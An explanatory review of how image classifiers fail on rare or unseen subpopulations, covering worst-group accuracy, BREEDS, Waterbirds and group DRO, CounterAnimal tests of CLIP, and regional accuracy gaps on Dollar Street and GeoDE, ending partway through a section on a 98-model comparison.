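# Robustness of image classifiers to underrepresented and AI-generated image subpopulations

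## What a subpopulation is and how failure on it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Developers mostly judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even when the classifier fails on most images of a less common kind, such as cats in snow or a dog breed that rarely appears in the training data. A subpopulation (or subgroup) is a set of images within a class or dataset that share a recognisable property, such as a background, subtype or style. Subpopulation shift is a change in how common subpopulations are between training and use, including cases where one was absent from training.

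Researchers measure the resulting failures with special test sets. Some contain photographs, and others contain synthetic images made by a graphics engine or a generative AI model. When a classifier mislabels a synthetic image, it can be hard to tell whether the error comes from the classifier or the image.

### The dataset and the models

Most of this work is based on ImageNet-1k, a dataset from a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the competition as the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition. It had 1,000 object classes and almost 1.5 million images, compared with 20 classes and about 20,000 images in the earlier PASCAL VOC benchmark. The name ImageNet-1k now refers to the 2012 edition, which has roughly 1.3 million training images in total and 50 validation images per class. Some of its classes are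 very specific, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

For years the best image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ResNet-50 is the usual example. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the kind of neural network then standard for text, could compete with them and take less computation to train, once it had learned from enough images. The paper's vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches. In ViT-B/16, the base size, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture yields 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), adds a code for its position, and puts one extra vector in front to represent the whole picture. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, which updates every vector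 with a weighted mix of all the vectors, and a feedforward part, a small network that processes each vector on its own. Finally, the classification head, a single layer of weights, converts the extra vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

A pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained on a large dataset. Others use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own images.

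OpenAI's CLIP classifies images without a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training two networks together, one for images and one for text, to predict which text belongs with which image. At each training step, the networks matched images against a new set of 32,768 texts. To classify an image, the user writes out the class names, and CLIP picks the text whose vector best matches the image's vector. CLIP doesn't need to be trained on those particular classes, so researchers can run it on almost any test set.

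A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt. Most are diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, each guided by the prompt. A researcher can use one to generate a thousand pictures of buses in the desert within a day. Each picture is labeled with the class named in the prompt. If the model failed to draw that object, the label is wrong and the picture is called an out-of-class image.

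### Average, group and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set falls into k groups. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ be the accuracy on each group, meaning the number of its images that the classifier gets right divided by the number of images in it. Let w₁, w₂, …, wₖ be each group's share of the test set, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

- average accuracy = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ
- group-balanced accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ) / k
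- worst-group accuracy = the smallest of A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ

If a classifier has 96% accuracy on common images and 50% on rare ones, and 95% of the test images are common, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 50% = 93.7%. If the test set instead contained equal numbers of each, the average would drop to 73%, even though the classifier and the difficulty of each group would be unchanged. Its worst-group accuracy, here its accuracy on the rare images, is 50% in both cases.

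*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines subpopulation shift as a setting where the training data and the data in use are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Nobody knows the new proportions in advance, so the goal is the classifier with the lowest error under the worst possible proportions. This is the same as the lowest error on the worst group, because a weighted average is never worse than its worst component and equals it when that component has all the weight. Average accuracy therefore cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the proportions change. This guarantee covers only groups that somebody has listed, and it holds only if the kind of images within each group stays the same.

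Groups are usually combinations of a class and an attribute. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the class is often whether the person's hair is blond and the attribute is gender, which gives four groups. The largest group has 44% of the 162,770 training images, and the smallest has 0.9%, or 1,387 images. A classifier could misclassify every image in the smallest group and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on data with the same proportions.

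A model with a high worst-group score can still have low precision on some class. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. On the datasets Yang and colleagues plotted, worst-case precision fell as the worst-group score rose. This makes sense because a model that labels more people blond will find more of the rare blond men but also mislabel more people who aren't blond. In a medical test, where false alarms can do harm, one would want to see both numbers.

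The choice of metric also matters before testing, because developers use it to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. When Yang and colleagues picked models by overall validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy averaged 15.0 points below the best they could have achieved by picking differently. When they picked by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no knowledge of subgroups, the gap was only 1.8 points.

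### Four kinds of shift

"Rare in training" covers several situations, and the remedies differ. Yang and colleagues separate them with a formula. They treat an image as a set of core features, which belong to the object itself, plus attributes such as background or lighting. By Bayes' theorem the probability of class y, given the core features c and an attribute a, is a product of three terms:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

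The first term is the evidence from the object, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. If an attribute has nothing to do with the class, the second term equals 1 and has no effect. Otherwise, the attribute can cause errors. For example, suppose cats and dogs are equally common in a training set, and 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs are indoors. An indoor background then multiplies the odds of "cat" by nine, whichever animal is in the picture.

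This is a *spurious correlation*, in which an attribute is associated with a class in training but not in use. Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, is the best-known test of it. In *attribute imbalance*, some value of an attribute is scarce, so the model has fewer examples of it to learn from. In *class imbalance*, a whole class is scarce, which skews the third term of the formula and makes the model less likely to predict that class. *Attribute generalization* means that the attribute never occurred in training, or never with that class, so the training data provides no estimate of the second term. One dataset can have several of these problems at once.

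Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets, six containing everyday images and the rest containing text and medical data. In one experiment, they split each network into its feature extractor and its final classifier, then rebalanced the training of one part or the other so that every group counted equally, or every class where group labels were missing. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

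| Kind of shift | An example from the datasets | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Cats mostly indoors, dogs mostly outdoors | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Chest X-rays with few patients from some groups of race and gender | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Clinical notes used to predict death, which is the rarer outcome | +11.9 | −0.2 |
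| Attribute generalization | Objects in settings that never occurred with them in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The pattern suggests that under a spurious correlation the network has usually learned the features needed to recognise the object and only gives them the wrong weights, so a new final layer helps a lot. Reweighting cannot help when the attribute was missing from training, because there is nothing to reweight. The methods in the comparison made real progress on two of the four kinds and none on attribute generalization.

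In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used datasets with several labelled attributes to build training sets with a spurious correlation, a scarce attribute value, a missing attribute value, or combinations of these, and tested 26 methods. Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Spurious correlation was clearly the hardest, and adding another shift to it made almost no further difference. They left only 1% of counterexamples in the training sets with a spurious correlation, so the ranking partly reflects how severe they made each shift. They also found that a method which helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others, which seems to conflict with the table above. However, they measured average accuracy on a test set where all attribute values are equally common, while Yang and colleagues measured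 accuracy on the worst group, and a method can improve average accuracy without improving worst-group accuracy.

Pretraining helped in both studies. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, starting from ImageNet weights instead of from scratch raised a ViT's score from 49.6% to 78.5% on the constructed shifts, and from 50.6% to 70.9% on three datasets with naturally occurring shifts (wildlife cameras, satellite images and tumour slides). Yang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that larger and more varied pretraining data raised worst-group accuracy, and that neither ViTs nor ResNets were clearly better. But pretraining on a huge collection does not guarantee good performance. Without any further training, the larger of two CLIP models scored 86.2% on the constructed shifts but 29.1% on the three natural datasets.

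### A subpopulation missing from training: BREEDS

The hardest of the four kinds is also difficult to test, because one has to be sure that the subpopulation was absent from the training data. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) does this without collecting new images. It merges ImageNet classes into broad superclasses such as "dog", trains a model on some of the original classes within each, and tests it on the rest. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Because all the images come from one dataset, gathered in one way, the training and test images of dogs differ in little besides breed.

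ImageNet classes already have places in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, but its hierarchy works poorly for grouping them into superclasses. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" in WordNet but look nothing alike. The branch under "dog" is 25 times the size of the branch under "cat", so the same depth in the tree can mean a breed in one place and a whole family of animals in another. Some entries also have several parents, which would put one image into two superclasses. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rebuilt the hierarchy by hand, grouping things by how they look and putting equally specific things at the same distance from the root. They used it to create four tasks of differing breadth. One of these, Living-17, has 17 superclasses of living things, each with two original classes for training and two for testing.

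Santurkar and colleagues found that standard models lost a significant part of their accuracy on subclasses missing from their training. People doing comparable tasks were hardly affected by the change of subclass, so the superclasses do look coherent to humans. Models that were better on the familiar subclasses also tended to be better on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining just the last layer on the new subclasses recovered only part of the loss, which means that the models had never learned some of the features needed to recognise those subclasses. Training methods designed to handle blur, noise and similar corruption gave small gains.

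Those results are for models from 2020, and later results were not much more encouraging. In 2023 Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the 17 superclasses in Living-17, which is a stricter test than average accuracy. Ordinary training gave 27.7% and the best of the other methods gave 33.1%. They trained these networks from scratch, unlike those for their other image datasets, presumably because a network with standard ImageNet weights has already been trained on the breeds that the test is supposed to withhold. The same problem applies to any pretrained model, especially one like CLIP, whose training set is so large that it is hard to say what was missing from it.

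### Why the worst group looks worse as groups multiply

Worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows, whatever the model, because the minimum of many noisy numbers tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. It applies style transfer, which gives one image the colours and texture of another, to 12 image datasets covering birds, aircraft, textures and other subjects. Each dataset has 20 classes and 20 styles, which makes 400 groups. The experiments on fairness between groups used K classes and K styles, with K between 2 and 12, which makes K² groups. On the texture and aircraft datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as K grew, while accuracy over all groups stayed fairly high.

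Their statistical argument treats the accuracies of the K² groups as independent draws from one distribution. Another draw can lower the minimum or leave it alone, but never raise it. For a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ they give the expected minimum as

μ − σ √(2 ln K²)

With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, this comes to about 72% for 4 groups and 63% for 400. The paper presents the formula as exact, but it is an approximation for scores that follow a bell curve, and it overstates the drop. The true expected minimum in this example is about 75% for 4 groups and 65% for 400, so it still falls as the number of groups grows.

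The lowest score among many subpopulations can be low by chance, especially when each has few test images, because small samples make scores noisier. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of 100 subpopulations, the lowest score will be about 75% with 500 test images per subpopulation, and about 65% with 50. A reader who saw only the 65% would wrongly conclude that the classifier has a weak spot.

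Worst-group accuracy in these experiments depends on more than chance. A task with more classes is harder, and the particular classes and styles matter a lot. For one training method on the aircraft images, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.6% with K = 2 to 69.4% with K = 4, then fell to 21.5% with K = 8. Still, a minimum over 64 groups is not comparable with a minimum over 4, so results from benchmarks with different numbers of groups should not be ranked together.

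Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging over the few worst groups instead, at least when choosing between models. They tried this with the three worst groups on six datasets. With K = 8, the models chosen this way did better in the final test on five of the six datasets, even though that test still used only the single worst group. With K = 4, they did better on only three of the six.

### Where the test images come from

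BREEDS regroups existing images, so it works only for subpopulations that ImageNet contains in quantity. For the rest, researchers can obtain images in four ways. They can take new photographs, which gives them control over the content but is slow and expensive. They can search the web or an existing archive, where the results depend on the captions and the search tool. They can render 3D models with a graphics engine, which lets them change one factor, such as the background, and keep everything else fixed, but the images look somewhat artificial. Or they can generate images from prompts, which is cheap and allows almost any subject. Each method can introduce a confounding shift, an unintended difference between test and training images that affects accuracy along with the difference under study. For example, if photographs of dogs on beaches are also smaller and blurrier than those in ImageNet,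 the size and blur account for part of any drop in accuracy.

Two questions are worth asking of every benchmark of this sort: are the labels right, and how did its makers select the images?

A wrong label can make a classifier's correct answer count as an error. If a classifier recognises 90% of the objects present, but 20% of the generated pictures do not show the object in the prompt, its measured accuracy will be around 72%, and the image generator will have caused 18 points of the measured error. Researchers can filter out-of-class images, but the filter is often itself a model with blind spots. Mussard and colleagues had a related problem, since a repainted photograph may no longer be recognisable. They judged samples from 200 style images, trained a second program on those judgements to sort the rest, and then checked that classifiers trained on repainted images kept more than 80% of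 the accuracy they had on the originals. This check is sensible, but the drop in accuracy also indicates that some information was lost.

The way test images are selected can distort a classifier's score even when every label is correct. Benchmark makers often want hard images, and a quick way to get them is to keep only those that an existing model, called the surrogate model, gets wrong. For example, two classifiers might each be right on 900 of the same 1,000 correctly labelled images, with 40 errors in common. If the first is the surrogate and only its 100 errors stay in the test set, it scores 0% and the second scores 60%, even though they were equally accurate on the full set.

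## Animals on unusual backgrounds: Waterbirds and CounterAnimal

Waterbirds tests whether a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds recognises the bird or relies on the background. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water and most landbirds are on land, so the type of bird is spuriously correlated with the background. CounterAnimal, a newer dataset, tests CLIP for the same weakness using unedited photographs.

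### Birds pasted onto new scenes

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photos in Caltech-UCSD Birds, which labels each bird's species and exact outline, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a dataset of locations. The waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards. All other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, with the rest on the opposite background. The largest and smallest counts below are published figures, and the other two follow from the 95% rule.

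| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. But it would get every image in the two small groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a thought experiment to explain why training tends towards this shortcut. If the training set contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the same images and labels could also train a classifier to tell water from land, and nothing in the data would show which task the developer intended. In Waterbirds, the 240 images in the two small groups are the only evidence that the label depends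 on the bird rather than the background.

In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half the images of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background. This leaves enough images to measure accuracy properly in the groups that are rare in training. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would therefore average 95%, even though it would get only half of the test images right.

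### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in the standard way, by minimising the average loss over all training images. (The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.) The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but had not learned enough from these exceptions to classify new ones reliably.

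Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the mean loss on the training images of group g, for a network with weights θ, the method looks for

θ* = arg min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws an image from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the network to reduce the loss on that image, scaling the update by q_g. Groups with high losses gain weight quickly. If one group's loss stayed at 1.0 and the other three stayed at 0.1, a step size of 0.01 would raise the first group's weight from 25% to 97% after 500 updates to each group. The method needs a group label for every training image, but not for the images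 it classifies later.

Group DRO was disappointing with standard settings. A large network can fit all its training images, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves group DRO little to improve. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, while on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by preventing a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, group DRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and ordinary training fell to 21.3%. The fall makes sense because ordinary training minimizes average loss, and a network that can't fit every image lowers that loss most by fitting the large groups.

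Even then, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave small groups more weight by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. This change raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

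They also compared group DRO with a simpler use of the labels, drawing equally often from each group during training. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds after a wider search for good settings.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the groups, since equal sampling alone gains 24 points. The search also benefited from a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what a developer would usually have.

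### Twenty methods without group labels

Yang and colleagues included Waterbirds in their 2023 comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets. In their main setting, neither the training nor the validation images had group labels, so methods designed to use them used class labels instead. Group DRO reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, only 4 points more than ordinary training.

Deep feature reweighting scored highest on Waterbirds, at 89.0%. It keeps a trained network fixed and retrains only the last layer on balanced data, normally taken from held-out images. The held-out images of Waterbirds have balanced backgrounds, which probably accounts for part of the method's lead. CRT, a similar method that retrains the classifier, scored 76.3% on Waterbirds, but the two methods were almost level over all 12 datasets, averaging 66.2% and 66.1%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training.

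Results on individual datasets varied widely around those averages. Deep feature reweighting beat ordinary training on six datasets, by as much as 34 points on one set of chest X-rays, and did worse on the other six. Good performance on Waterbirds shows that a method can handle a strong, simple correlation between two classes and two backgrounds, but it is weak evidence of how the method will perform on datasets with other kinds of shift.

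### Do pretrained vision transformers resist the background?

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks (Big Transfer ResNets) on Waterbirds with ordinary training. They compared versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, with versions pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which they say has 12.8 million. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

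| Model | Size (million weights) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | 86 | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| ViT, small | 22 | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT, tiny | 6 | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, triple width | 211 | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 43 | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 75.1% | 63.5% |

With the larger pretraining set, the base ViT did better than a ResNet more than twice its size, and it came close to group DRO without using any group labels. With the smaller set, every ViT did worse than every ResNet. The ViTs in the last column are a variant called DeiT, with the same architecture but different data augmentation (random changes to the training images) in pretraining, which may explain some of the 45-point difference for the base ViT. The comparison is cleaner for the ResNets, which gained 12 to 20 points from the larger set.

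Ghosal and colleagues also tested the effect of the background by pasting each bird onto both a water scene and a land scene. They counted how often a model that classified one image correctly gave the same answer for the other. The base ViT did so for 93.9% of pairs and the largest ResNet for 92.9%, a much smaller difference than in worst-group accuracy. The test used 11,788 pairs, which is also the total number of images in Waterbirds' training, validation and test sets, so it seems to include birds the models saw in training. That would make the models look more consistent than they are on new birds.

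They attribute the ViTs' advantage to learning more from the exceptions. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy fell close to chance. A small ViT's accuracy fell less, although it also made many errors. With longer fine-tuning, the ViT's average accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes through the training set, but its accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about 50.

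They also attributed some of the robustness to attention. At test time, they prevented image patches from exchanging information with distant patches, and worst-group accuracy dropped steadily as they tightened the limit. But the network was trained with unrestricted attention, so restricting it might lower accuracy even if attention doesn't make the network less reliant on the background.

Yang and colleagues later found that neither ViTs nor ResNets were clearly better. Their results support the claim about pretraining data more than the claim about architecture.

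### When the minority group itself changes

Group DRO protects against changes in how common the groups are, but it assumes that the images within each group stay similar between training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests cases where this assumption fails. In its version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In its version of CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in the training set and all wear glasses in the test set.

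The CelebA change did much more damage. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, and a method called progressive data expansion, which had been the best on the original dataset, fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. Jo and colleagues' own method extends group DRO by letting each image's vector move a little before the network computes the loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of the mean, over images x in group g, of [ max loss over all z′ with ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε/√n_g ]

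Here z(x) is the vector that enters the last layer, and ε sets how far it may move. Because the limit depends on group size, vectors of waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of landbirds on land. The method scored 72.1% on the changed CelebA, which is better than the other methods but 18 points below its score on the original.

On Waterbirds, group DRO seemed to improve after the change, from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to an error that earlier researchers had found in the dataset, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original task, so the change had actually lowered its score by 2.4 points. The correction raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, whereas the five methods that used group labels on the uncorrected dataset all scored between 89.2% and 90.8%. Those older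 results are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

### Doing without group labels in training

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, describe a method that avoids it by looking for images that fit their own class poorly. After a short period of ordinary training, ProME computes a margin for each image:

s(x) = cos(φ(x), μ_own) − cos(φ(x), μ_other)

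where φ(x) is the image's vector, μ_own and μ_other are the average vectors of its own class and the other class, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A waterbird on land should have a low margin if the network relies on backgrounds. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with a penalty on differences between the two halves. Finally, it fits a new last layer on validation images that do have group labels.

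ProME reached 93.1% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with published figures of 92.9% for deep feature reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Much of that accuracy depended on the labelled validation images. Given the share of waterbirds in the dataset, the balanced validation set must contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. When the researchers fitted the last layer on group-balanced training images instead, mean worst-group accuracy over ten runs fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. The scores of four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the researchers fitted a new last layer and by 1.25 points afterwards. The version without the penalty finished at 90.7% and the matching version with it at 90.3%, so the penalty made no clear difference to the final classifier. The best published method in their comparison that used no group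 labels for training or validation reached 88.1%.

### Dividing a data budget

If a developer can pay for a fixed number of new images, the obvious plan is to make all groups the same size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They use a simplified model in which an image has two sets of features, one for the bird and one for the background, each following a bell curve. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the features separate the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds, and let τ be the weight that the classifier gives to the background relative to the bird. If the classifier has no general preference for either class, the model implies these accuracies:

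- usual background: Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))
- unusual background: Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With balanced training data τ is zero, and for m₁ = m₂ = 2 every group has an accuracy of 92.1%. Pan and colleagues calculated the mean accuracy over the four groups for more than 100,000 different mixes of training data, and the best tenth all had at least about 91.8%. Many unbalanced mixes are therefore nearly as good as balance by this measure.

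A mix that lowers mean accuracy by 0.3 points can lower worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points. With τ = 0.1, the mean would still be 91.8%, but the formulas give an accuracy of 93.9% on usual backgrounds and 89.7% on unusual ones.

Pan and colleagues also use the slope of the mean accuracy to decide which groups to enlarge. They tested this on a skewed version of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images. Repeating images from the small groups until all four groups were the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, about the same as the 37.6% without resampling. Resampling toward the mix their model recommended raised it to 54.1%. They chose this starting mix because the model predicted a large advantage there, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Their results for removing images from the large groups contain a mistake, because the reported mean over the groups (77.7%) is lower than the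 reported worst-group accuracy (83.7%).

### CounterAnimal: real photographs and CLIP

CLIP can classify the Waterbirds images without training on them, so it can't learn the correlation between bird and background from that dataset, but the background still affects its accuracy. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. However, few users would give a classifier a picture like a gull pasted into a bamboo forest.

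Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on realistic images. They argued that researchers had designed existing test sets around the errors of models trained on ImageNet, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal that correspond to ImageNet-1k classes. The team took photographs from iNaturalist, where people share pictures of wildlife, and removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Each animal has a "common" group of photographs with a usual background, such as polar bears on snow, and a "counter" group with a less usual but plausible one, such as polar bears on grass. The drop in accuracy between the two groups is meant to measure how much a model relies on the background.

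*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original study lost more than 5 points. One large ViT trained on the DataComp dataset lost about 10 points, and a still larger ViT trained on a filtered dataset of 5 billion images lost about 6. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better pretraining data both reduced the problem. The backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models, which the project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes as more robust than CLIP.

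That comparison is open to a serious objection, because CounterAnimal's backgrounds were chosen using CLIP's own results. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, describes the easy group as animals on common backgrounds that CLIP classifies correctly, and the hard group as animals on less common backgrounds where CLIP is likely to fail. Selecting backgrounds this way can create a drop by itself. Suppose CLIP's true accuracy for an animal were 80% on each of ten backgrounds, with 100 photographs per background. By chance, the best and worst measured accuracies would differ by about 12 points. If those two backgrounds became the easy and hard groups, CLIP would show a 12-point drop on the same photographs, and a model with unrelated errors would show none. CounterAnimal also requires one background to be common and the other unusual, which limits this effect but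 doesn't remove it. The selection is less of a problem when comparing CLIP models with one another, since they probably share many of their errors.

Other researchers doubt that the background causes the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings before classification. For some models, including the two large ViTs, the drop stayed almost the same, so it can't be due to the background alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by hiding parts of each image and measuring how CLIP's answer changed. It attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and the animal's size in the image, and to confusion between similar species. Such factors can confound the comparison because animals in unusual places may also be further away or at odd angles.

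The ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models also depends on the test. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well models separate true images of a class from misleading ones, including 50 previously documented artefacts of the dataset. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than the linear classifiers used for comparison, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. Larger CLIP models also did better on CounterAnimal, but CLIP did worse than conventional classifiers only on that dataset, whose images were chosen using CLIP.

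## Household objects from different regions and incomes: Dollar Street and GeoDE

Dollar Street and GeoDE are collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. Researchers use them to compare a classifier's accuracy between regions and, with Dollar Street, between income levels. CounterAnimal varies an animal's surroundings, but in these photographs the objects also vary. For example, a stove may be a gas range in one home and a single burner in another.

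### Collecting and matching the images

Anna Rosling Rönnlund created Dollar Street at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) describes its aim as showing what life looks like at different income levels. Professional and volunteer photographers took pictures of everyday things in people's homes, such as beds and toothbrushes. The team also estimated each household's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices, according to *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024). The research dataset has 38,479 images from 63 countries, and monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671. Coverage is uneven. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada.

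Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned new photographs for *GeoDE* instead, paying more than 4,500 people through a company called Appen to photograph 40 kinds of object. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each and are spread roughly evenly over six regions. The researchers asked for one object per photo, well lit, unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame. They deliberately chose objects that were likely to look different in different parts of the world, so GeoDE probably shows larger gaps than a random selection of household objects would.

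An ImageNet classifier can only predict one of its 1,000 classes, so testing it on other datasets requires deciding which classes count as correct for each object. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) used an existing list for Dollar Street that pairs each of 96 object names with one ImageNet class. For GeoDE, they used a language program to find the ImageNet classes with the most similar names, then chose among them by hand. A GeoDE object can match many classes. For example, more than 20 ImageNet classes, mostly breeds, count as "dog". CLIP doesn't need a list of matches because it can classify images directly using the dataset's own object names.

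### Computing a regional gap

If a classifier's accuracies in k regions are P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ, Richards and colleagues define its geographic disparity as the largest difference between any two of them:

Δ = max over i and j of |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|

In practice they report Europe's accuracy minus Africa's, because models generally did best in Europe and worst in Africa. One example is Ramaswamy and colleagues' results on GeoDE for a CLIP model and a classifier trained on part of ImageNet.

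| Region | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

The gap between the best and worst of the six regions is 7.1 points for CLIP (85.8 − 78.7) and 7.2 points for the ImageNet classifier (69.9 − 62.7). With about 10,000 images per region, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 1 point.

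CLIP and the ImageNet classifier have the same accuracy gap in percentage points between African and European images, but CLIP, the more accurate model, has a larger relative difference in errors. It misclassifies 21.3% of African images and 14.2% of European ones, so its error rate is 1.5 times as high for African images. The ratio for the ImageNet classifier is 1.2.

### The gap in 98 models

Richards and colleagues tested 98 models spanning 16 architectures, from small convolutional networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs. They scored 80 of the models using the class lists and the other 18, nearly all CLIP models, using the original object names.

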